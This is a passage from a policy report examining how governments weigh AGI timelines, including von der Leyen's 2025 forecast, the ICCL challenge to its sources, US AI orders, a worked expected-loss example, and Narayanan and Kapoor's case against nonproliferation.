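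The rule applies to the normal technology view as well. In a comment on the 2024 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander wrote that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it. He accepted that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should also do some good if it is high. A slow retraining scheme would fail that second requirement. Narayanan and Kapoor's call for governments to stay ready to change course partly answers his objection, but only if governments can do so quickly.

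"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the compromise ministers tend to seek when advisers disagree is unlikely to work for AI, because a defence against one future can make the other more dangerous. People who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence want a few closely watched organisations to hold all the powerful AI, while those who fear its misuse by terrorists, governments or monopolists want to spread it widely so that nobody can dominate and defenders have good tools. A country that compromised by licensing a dozen developers might end up with weak competition and still have too many laboratories to watch.

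The AI Futures Project rejects this description of the choice. It says that hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban open-weight models while leaving the large companies alone, and that most proposals would regulate those companies or bind countries by treaty. Such measures could reduce both the power of the biggest developers and the danger of a runaway system. The group also questions whether spreading AI widely would help a government respond to a shock. By analogy, a state could cut off money to terrorists after an attack more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

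Whether the conflict is real therefore depends on the policy. Rules that apply only to the largest developers may avoid some of it, although a small competitor that grows large enough will face the same rules. Banning open-weight models would not avoid it. Narayanan and Kapoor see no conflict over transparency, and they think compromise over research funding is healthy.

### What governments neglect while they plan for AGI

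Other critics focus more on distorted priorities than on liberty. Their main target in 2024 was *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He predicted AGI by 2027 and a contest between the United States and China that would decide which country dominated the world.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare, warned that leaders who believed AGI was imminent could justify almost anything. They might nationalise laboratories, keep out foreign researchers or ban some large models, which could stifle the work needed to make AI safe. He compared this danger to the Cold War, when fear that one country after another would fall to communism led the United States to fight in Vietnam and support coups in Latin America. He argued that even one extra decade would make such desperate measures unnecessary, because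 researchers would have time to improve safety methods and diplomats would have time to build trust.

His reasons for expecting a delay have held up poorly. One was that the best model in July 2024 scored only 43% on a well-known set of abstract puzzles. Two years later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of that test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). His warning about panic does not depend on those scores, and panic becomes more likely as the date that leaders fear gets closer.

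The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raises a different objection. It argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects their citizens, because the race to build AGI seems likely to continue whatever they do. It also argues that AGI becomes a goal that overrides all others. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for example, dismissed the climate damage from data centres because he thought people would not coordinate to solve climate change, so AI had the best chance of solving it. Anyone who accepts that reasoning can excuse almost any harm today by pointing to a future benefit that nobody has to specify.

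The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI, partly from fear of Japanese competition, and the programme failed to meet its own goals. It shows that a government can waste a lot of money on a technology that arrives late, but it is weaker evidence about spending now, because most office workers never used the AI of the 1980s.

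*Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), an Internet Governance Project post, describes two mistakes behind the idea of an all-powerful AGI. People attribute human goals and a wish to survive to machines, and they assume that superior calculation would bring unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. According to the post, this myth diverts resources from the immediate risks of particular AI products, and the fear it creates can lead to overregulation and central control of the digital economy. The post introduced an earlier version of *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy.

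The AI Now Institute thinks the prospect of AGI leads governments to regulate too little, while the Internet Governance Project fears that it leads them to regulate too much. Both could be right about different policies. A government could exempt AI companies from rules that protect workers while requiring licences for their most powerful models. But the two groups would want opposite corrections, so a minister who agrees that AGI is a distraction still doesn't know what to do instead.

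None of these critics measures what officials stopped doing when they started to think about AGI. The AI Futures Project counters that, by its estimate, papers on subjects such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment at major AI conferences by at least ten to one. But counting conference papers doesn't measure government budgets or how ministers spend their time. A better test would be to check one department's accounts to see whether money for AGI preparations came out of its work on existing AI.

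### The case for acting on a small chance

The AI Futures Project's strongest objection is that the critique of probabilities seems to treat great uncertainty about a danger as a reason to "act as if you're certain that it's safe". Its example is the start of the coronavirus pandemic. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups of observers. One saw how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a global disaster. The other thought very bad outcomes unlikely because most of the world rarely changes quickly. Governments that sided with the second group lost time they could not get back.

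The pandemic is a convenient example, as the AI Futures Project partly admits by mentioning the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. Epidemiologists could use earlier pandemics as a reference class and had a good model of how infections multiply, while Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable basis for forecasting AI. The AI Futures Project replies that many people still called the danger speculative at the time, and that the sensible course was to act on the best guess available.

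Its other argument is that some preparations for AGI may come too late if they are put off. In the same way, a country that decides today to rely on nuclear power may need decades to build the plants, and a doctor cannot undo years of careless antibiotic prescriptions that let bacteria become resistant. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the United States will be unable to slow the riskiest AI research later unless it prepares now. Among other doubts, the piece acknowledges that governments might regulate so badly that they do more harm than good. It therefore recommends measures aimed only at AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for robustness, though it comes from people who take the danger more seriously.

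Narayanan and Kapoor answer arguments from a small chance of catastrophe by comparing them to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal reasoned that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile, because the reward is infinite. Similarly, if extinction counts as the loss of every future human life, any probability above zero seems to justify any measure. Even if the losses are finite, a 1% chance of billions of deaths would seem to call for drastic steps, so an unfounded estimate of 1% could do great damage. The comparison works against people who simply multiply a guess by an enormous number, but less well against those who ask for modest, cheap preparations, which can be worthwhile even when the possible losses are merely large.

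### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these disagreements are related. Suppose a government must choose between restricting AI development and investing in resilience. It scores the harm that would remain under each policy, including the policy's own drawbacks.

| Invented losses | If AGI comes soon | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 60 | 30 |
| Resilience | 100 | 10 |

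Restriction saves 40 if AGI comes soon and costs an extra 20 if it does not. Let p be the probability that AGI comes soon. The expected loss is 60p + 30(1 − p) under restriction and 100p + 10(1 − p) under resilience, so restriction is the better choice when

40p > 20(1 − p)

which means when p is above one third.

Suppose the losses from early AGI are ten times larger, 600 under restriction and 1,000 under resilience, and the other two figures stay the same. Restriction then reduces the loss by 400 if AGI comes soon, and the threshold falls to 20 / 420, or about 5%. In its simplest form, the short-timeline argument is that a government that thinks early AGI very unlikely should still restrict AI if the possible loss is large enough.

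The argument fails if restriction does not work. Suppose the loss from early AGI is 1,000 under either policy, perhaps because other countries build the same systems a few months later. Restriction then prevents no loss if AGI comes soon and still causes a loss of 20 if it does not, so no probability of early AGI below certainty justifies it, however high the stakes. The same is true if restriction is as likely to add 400 to the loss as to take 400 away, because its expected benefit is then zero. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting access to AI could well make catastrophes worse, so large stakes do not persuade them.

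A reader's comment below *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of doom are not enough to decide policy, because officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, they can compare trying to deflect it with doing nothing. For AI, it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

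The government has a third option, which the table leaves out. It could spend 5 on drafting laws and training inspectors, invest in resilience in the meantime, and restrict AI only after a clear warning. Under the first set of losses, it would lose 65 if AGI comes soon and 15 if it does not. This option beats the other two whenever p is between one eighth and three quarters, a range that includes most of the disagreement over dates. But it works only if the warning comes early enough. If the inspectors need three years of training and the warning comes one year ahead, the government will have spent the 5 on a plan it cannot carry out in time.

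Agreeing on dates would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved. Kokotajlo's median forecast in November 2025 gave even odds of strong AGI by 2030, which is above the threshold in both versions of the example in which restriction reduces the loss. If restriction does not reduce the loss, he should oppose it even at those odds. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in ten should still support restriction in the higher-stakes version if it would save 400.

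## How far officials took their timelines from AI developers

Officials weighing restrictions on AI need some estimate of how soon AGI might arrive. Critics say many officials took theirs from the companies that build AI, which raise money on the promise that AGI is near. Eryk Salvaggio made this charge in Tech Policy Press in March 2025, warning that "when policymakers buy the hype, the public pays for it". He thought policymakers had grown eager to please firms that claim they can deliver AGI.

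It is hard to prove that officials took their timelines from developers, because an official and a developer may name the same date after looking at the same test results. A copied forecast adds no new evidence, and counting it as a second opinion can change a decision. Suppose a minister starts with a one-in-five chance that AGI comes soon, or odds of 1 to 4. A developer's forecast persuades her to double the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of one third. An agency then gives her the same date. If the agency ran its own tests, she might reasonably double the odds again and reach an even chance. If it got the date from the developer, she should stay at one third. With the first set of invented losses in the earlier example, restricting AI is the better choice only above one third, so counting the copied date as new evidence would make restriction look like the better choice.

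To judge how far officials relied on AI developers' timelines, it helps to know what each official expected and by when, what source they cited, and whether the government had its own evidence. Whether funding or legislation followed is a separate question, because politicians say many things in speeches that never lead to spending.

### A sentence in a European budget speech

The clearest case of copying is a speech about the EU's next long-term budget that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave on 20 May 2025. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The text of her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) gives no source for either date.

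Von der Leyen had been more careful in February 2025, when she said in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. By May she was presenting the forecast as the Commission's own, with no new evidence to explain the change. The date also fits what developers were saying. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written in October 2024 that what he called powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

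The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used EU transparency rules to ask the Commission for the evidence and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It also named Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, who all run companies that profit when people expect a great deal of AI. The fourth person it named was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

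On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories, and within a week there were more than 200. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, quotes the central passage, in which the signatories call the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also worried about the Commission's work as a regulator. An institution that repeats a company's claims about its products may later find it awkward to question them.

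The signatories had a strong case but simplified it. Their passage on the Commission's sources names the three executives but omits Bengio, who does not sell AI and has spent years warning about it. His slides for a September 2025 conference of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, show how a university scientist can reach a view similar to the executives'. *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025) presents the trend in benchmark scores as a trend towards AGI and lists the main remaining gaps, including incoherent reasoning and weak planning. The talk came after the budget speech, so it cannot have been a source for it, but it does show that EU officials were also hearing about AGI from outside the industry.

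The signatories also complained that the executives' claims lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof". No forecast can be formally proven, and requiring such proof would also prevent the Commission from planning for floods. But the Commission could have given a reason for choosing 2026 over 2030 or 2040, and naming four well-known people does not explain that choice.

Another detail suggests that the Commission assembled its sources after the speech. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT, and that the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. A spokesperson said staff use AI in their daily work under human oversight. An official may have asked a chatbot to find supporting quotations months after the speech. But an official who already had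 the evidence might also have used it to find a web address again, so the link doesn't prove that the sources were gathered later.

When the letter appeared, the Commission retreated. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year and was saying only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier words "we expect", although approaching human reasoning is a weaker claim than matching it.

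Von der Leyen's prediction is also too vague to test. One reader could cite the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 to argue that she was right on time, while another could cite AI's trouble with booking a flight to argue that she was badly wrong.

### What the forecast did to the EU's budget

The AI remarks were a minor part of von der Leyen's speech, and her argument would be just as strong without them. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, because the EU commits 90% of its money at the start of each seven-year cycle and keeps flexible reserves worth less than 4%. Right after the forecast, she said that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next cycle. She then turned to storms, floods and heatwaves.

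Von der Leyen also promised regional aid and farm subsidies a central place in the next budget. A Commission that expected machines to reason like people in 2026 would surely have said more about it than two sentences. In the terms used at the start of this report, she was asking for room to make contingency plans, and she supported the request with someone else's forecast. The proposal that followed fits this reading. *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* describes the €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034 as "more flexible", among other things.

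Spending on computing is more closely connected to AGI. In Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced 12 "AI factories", public supercomputers for start-ups and scientists, with €10 billion of investment. Eunews (2025) reports that larger "gigafactories" for training very large models would follow. In its AI Continent plan that spring, the Commission wrote that the next generation of models was expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". By September the EU hoped to raise €20 billion for the gigafactories, and companies had submitted proposals worth €230 billion, according to ChemXplore's *Keynote by President von der Leyen*.

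The EU's computing policy combines an expectation of AGI with a large sum of money. But the EU had other reasons to want computing power, above all its dependence on American companies, and a supercomputer is useful to scientists whether or not AGI arrives. The gigafactories are harder to justify without very large models to train. Nobody has shown how much spending the forecast added, which would require estimating how much smaller the plans would have been if the Commission had expected slower progress.

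In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) try to add up the cost of AI hype. They list about €7 million over three years for GPT@EC, the Commission's chatbot project; nearly €200 million the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024; and a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The first two items have little to do with AGI, because the chatbot is an office tool and the cloud contracts began before ChatGPT existed.

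The critics' other main target is the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. The Commission may well be credulous here, but about AI that people can already buy. The strategy consists largely of measures to get particular industries to adopt AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help useful AI spread. The critics' case is weaker when they treat enthusiasm for chatbots as evidence that officials expect AGI.

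The same applies to their German example. Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digitalisation, said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence, offered no evidence, and endorsed Huang in the same speech. His claim was extravagant, but it was about the present and included no timeline that he could have copied.

### The call for an American Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

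The recommendation contains no date for AGI, so the commissioners cannot have copied one from a developer. But it assumes that AGI is close enough to race for and that whoever gets it first will gain a great deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had argued both points five months earlier in *Situational Awareness*, where he also proposed a government project. The similarity is striking, but it does not establish that the commissioners took the idea from him.

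One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells software to the US military. He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This argument is about the stakes and would apply equally to AGI in 2027 or 2047. The industry's interest is clearer in the proposal's details. A reader points out in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) that the commissioners wanted Congress to provide contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.

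A commission of this kind can only advise. A year later the White House did launch a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research. President Trump's executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear energy. The secretary then had to try to demonstrate a first working version of a shared computing platform on at least one of them within 270 days of the order, if money was available. A project to find better battery materials, for example, can succeed without anyone building AGI.

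### Ben Buchanan and the missing consensus

Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, is the American official critics cite most. In March 2025, soon after leaving office, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. Klein said in his introduction that person after person from AI laboratories and government had been telling him the same thing. This could reflect broad agreement, or it could equally come from a small group of people who talk to one another all the time.

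Salvaggio tracked how the definition of AGI changed during the conversation. It began as a system that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. It then narrowed to "extraordinarily capable" systems, widened again to cover almost any cognitive task, and ended as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio noted that a pocket calculator arguably meets the last definition, because it replaced people who did sums for a living. A forecast based on such a loose definition is hard to trace to a source and hard for a ministry to use.

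Buchanan was better placed than von der Leyen to have his own evidence. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI with its British counterpart in late 2024. Such tests might have shown him how quickly the models were improving, but not when AGI would arrive. By the time he made his forecast, it had no policy to influence, because Trump had reversed Biden's AI policies in January.

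The main evidence that officials departed from scientific opinion is a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Salvaggio reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about a method rather than a date, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 through a new method would have answered with the majority. The survey gives good reason to doubt that bigger models will be enough, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

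Officials had access to a source with less of a stake in AI timelines. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and about 30 governments and the EU supported, appeared in January 2025. It concluded that progress over the following months and years could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that experts disagreed about which to expect. Von der Leyen wanted a flexible budget to allow for this uncertainty, so quoting the report would have supported her case better than citing a date.

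### Where the British concern came from

The idea that AI might destroy humanity also reached governments partly through the industry. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares official documents from before and after 2023. A 2016 American document and a 2021 European one do not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, von der Leyen repeated the words of an open letter from that May, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

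The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed that letter, and so had Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The comparison of documents also leaves out an obvious alternative explanation, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the European document and the speech. Many people with no commercial interest in AI changed their minds about it because of ChatGPT.

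Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of the same three companies in May 2023. In a speech that October he said that humanity could lose control of AI through superintelligence "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He gave no date and told people not to lose sleep over it. If Sunak got his concern from the companies, he stated it much more weakly than they had. His government had also put £100 million into a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, so some of the money spent after the companies' warnings went to checking those warnings.

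### What governments can measure for themselves

Some of the British institute's results give no further reason for alarm. For example, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck on the institute's simulated industrial network. The American institute continued after the change of administration but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The EU has built up its own AI staff. After the news about Mythos, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical skill to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, replied that its AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the size of a further team at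 38. These teams are small compared with the workforce of a leading AI company, but 40 specialists are enough to check whether evidence supports a chief executive's forecast.

Governments still depend on developers for access to their models. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed Anthropic to offer it access before it could examine Mythos. In the United States, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made early access voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

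The same order shows how a government can act on AI without adopting anyone's timeline. Federal agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models pass a threshold and count as "covered frontier models". Officials need to know only what the model being tested can do. They still depend partly on the companies, which decide whether to submit a model.

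Washington also showed that it could act without the companies' consent. Two weeks after the order, The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026) reported that US authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns. This went much further than anything that followed from von der Leyen's forecast, and the stated reason was security, not a prediction about AGI.

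None of this testing produces a date for AGI. Estimating one requires judging how long a trend will last and which abilities count as AGI, and government scientists have no special advantage in making those judgments. A ministry that adopted short timelines because of its own test results would still be relying on judgment about the future, even though it had independent evidence about current systems.

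### Officials who doubted AGI

Much of the Trump administration's policy has nothing to do with AGI, though it assumes that AI is enormously valuable. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), the AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. In a later list of its achievements, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration describes the plan as a call to remove burdensome regulation. These aims would make sense to someone who regards AI as a technology comparable to electricity.

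David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, went further in August 2025. Shortly after the disappointing release of GPT-5, he wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He argued that forecasters had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the best models were converging on similar levels of performance. His evidence supports only part of his conclusion. Similar scores show that no company had pulled away from its rivals, but not how fast they were all improving, since companies can speed up together.

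Sacks's remark is awkward for the critics, because people who doubt AGI can also have a financial interest. An investor who wants less regulation gains from telling a government that nothing drastic is about to happen. If an interest in the outcome disqualifies a source, it disqualifies these doubters as well as optimistic developers. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) notes that Sacks kept advising the president after leaving his post, and that Huang also advises him. Huang is one of the three executives whose optimism the Commission cited, and the administration he advised resisted tighter rules.

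In March 2026, officials in Washington and Westminster were still sceptical about recursive self-improvement, according to Shakeel Hashim. He wrote in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* that anyone who mentioned it there could expect "chuckles and Skynet jokes", a reference to the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, while in San Francisco the subject made people sombre. This was Hashim's impression, and he thinks officials should take the subject more seriously. But AI developers were by then saying openly that self-improvement had begun, so if officials had absorbed the developers' timelines as thoroughly as the critics say, he should have met less laughter.

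### "Super Intelligence" becomes an official term

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's president Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The different names suggest that neither government had committed itself to a view about superintelligence.

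Four days after the American announcement, Trump signed an order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, Trump argues in the order that today's most advanced systems have outgrown the older term. The order does not yet define the new term, but it directs officials to propose a federal definition. Because the order applies the term to models that people already use, officials who write it are not making a prediction.

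On the same day, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*, but no court can enforce it. A regulator might ask a bank for similar measures, and none of them depends on when AGI arrives. The companies also helped decide how their own claims, which need checking, would be checked.

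On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. His colleagues include Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who now runs research at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms. The industry can influence such a group through its members' former coworkers and habits of thought, without supplying a forecast.

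The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, which gives it until early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the force will also examine how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Like the US-China commissioners two years earlier, he assumes there is a race worth winning but doesn't say when it will end.

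Developments since then have so far been driven more by incidents than by forecasts. The encryption warning of 2 December used the new vocabulary, but it was about a set of specific discoveries. An official could have given the same advice, which was to upgrade, under the old name.

### How much of the charge holds

The critics are right about von der Leyen's sentence. She took a date that others had suggested and presented it to a budget conference as the Commission's view, without attributing it to them. When people asked for the evidence, the Commission mainly gave a list of names. An institution that regulates Anthropic and OpenAI should have noticed that it was relying on their chief executives. The list also included Bengio, which weakens this criticism but doesn't remove it.

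The charge is much weaker as an account of governments in general. Buchanan may have formed his view from government tests, from friends in the laboratories or from both, and outsiders cannot tell which. The US-China commissioners gave no date, and Sunak called the worst outcome very unlikely. The Trump administration gave the industry much of what it wanted while one of the administration's leading advisers was dismissing AGI. This last case is more instructive about company influence, because it shows that developers can win favourable policy from officials who do not believe their timelines.

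Governments' commitments have also followed forecasts less closely than the critics suggest. The EU's gigafactories are the most likely example of public money committed partly because officials expect AGI. Most of the other measures, such as secret hacking tests, an accord on auditors or a chatbot for civil servants, respond to existing AI, and a government could keep nearly all of them even if it stopped mentioning AGI.

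A timeline taken from AI developers may still be right. Developers see their models months before anyone else, so they have the best information about the near future, but they also have the strongest reasons to exaggerate it. An official who ignored everything Anthropic said would have missed an acceleration that METR later confirmed, though with a wide margin of error. However, the speed of AI research does not determine when AI will affect a hospital or a tax office. Most ministries need that part of the timeline, and developers are badly placed to judge it.

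When officials rely on a source with a stake in the matter, it is sensible to name the source and then look for a second one. If von der Leyen had said in May that three chief executives and one professor expected a leap in AI within a year, her audience could have judged how much weight to give the prediction. The ICCL needed an access request and about three months to learn who her sources were.

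## Government measures the view would drop or limit

Officials who distrust developers' AGI timelines still have to respond to proposals based on them, from licences for powerful models to an international slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They tolerate some milder restrictions, and a test they proposed in May 2026 helps show which ones.

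### The case against nonproliferation

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people already know how to build a capable model. Many organisations share their code, data and training methods, and even the cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a state or a rich company. Licensing developers in the United States would therefore work only if every other country that could afford such models did the same, which they think would require unprecedented international coordination.

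More organisations can also afford to train a given model each year, because better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost. Suppose a model costs C to train today and the cost of matching it halves every year. An organisation with a budget of B can then match it after

log₂(C / B)

years. With C at $100 million and B at $5 million, that is about 4.3 years. At first a regulator would have to watch only a few companies, but eventually it would have to watch everyone with $5 million to spend. Criminals would ignore the licensing rules from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a government determined to keep its restrictions working would need increasingly draconian powers.

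This reasoning is strongest against attempts to keep a particular dangerous ability scarce permanently. It is weaker against rules that cover only the newest models, because developers will probably keep spending heavily to train those, and a regulator could lift restrictions on older models as they became cheap.

Nonproliferation would also leave fewer companies supplying AI, so more programs would depend on the same model and share its flaws. The essay compares this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which targeted Microsoft Windows because so many people used it. Safety research would be weaker too, since only the staff of those few companies would have deep access to the best models.

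A country that relied on restriction could lose its whole defence if someone leaked one model's parameters or an adversary trained its own model. Having fewer companies makes a leak less likely. If each company independently has a 5% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 46% with twelve companies and 14% with three. But over five years, the chance is about 54% even with three companies. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a country that had spent those years guarding models instead of strengthening hospitals and power grids would be badly exposed. A government could do both, so the argument works only against relying on restriction alone.

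Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize design choices by AI companies that they class as nonproliferation, such as making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge, stopping customers from retraining it, or leaving safety decisions to the model itself. For example, a company might give a chatbot access to a user's search history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. They argue that such choices increase the danger they are meant to reduce, because they give AI systems more data and autonomy. This is a good objection to sharing search histories but a poor one to making a model forget how to produce a pathogen, because forgetting gives the model no extra power.

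### When a measure counts as extraordinary

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor weigh the three features of an extraordinary measure: precaution, burdens on people not responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking. They argue that precaution needs a stronger justification when a less restrictive measure could address the same risk.

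Extraordinary measures may burden the maker of a tool instead of the criminal who misuses it, deprive honest users of the tool, or bypass normal lawmaking. A measure can be extraordinary without doing all three. A rule about which models companies may release does the first two. Officials do the third when they rely on an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear weapons to show how much effort strict enforcement takes. Limiting their spread has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement was at least partly possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see no such physical bottleneck for AI.

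Advanced chips come close to being AI's equivalent of uranium, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of them and a government can track chips more easily than ideas. The comparison no longer holds once a company has trained a model, because a model is a file that anyone with access to it can copy. A government can slow the development of new models by controlling chips, but it cannot recall existing models that way.

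Narayanan and Kapoor's other main comparison is with the American controls on encryption software, which courts and later administrations reversed. Encryption had no physical bottleneck, and protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. They also cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Her first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, which was much closer to punishing those responsible for the crime.

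Some historical examples weaken the case for government restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that Americans accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. Encryption is also mainly a protective technology, while a model that can break into computers is useful for attack as well as defence, so officials could be right about AI even if they were wrong about encryption.

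### The test applied

The table shows the results of applying the test to seven kinds of measure, with government vetting split into voluntary and compulsory forms. Narayanan and Kapoor did not score the measures individually, so the entries in the three middle columns are inferences. The last column shows whether they have given the verdict themselves.

| Measure | Restricts before harm is shown? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? | Verdict | Basis |
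|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-led AGI programme | If it shuts out other developers | If it shuts out other developers | Not if Congress approves it | Drop | Inferred |
| Licences to train or release models | Yes | Yes | Not if Congress passes them | Drop | Stated |
| Bans on open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Not if Congress passes them | Drop | Stated |
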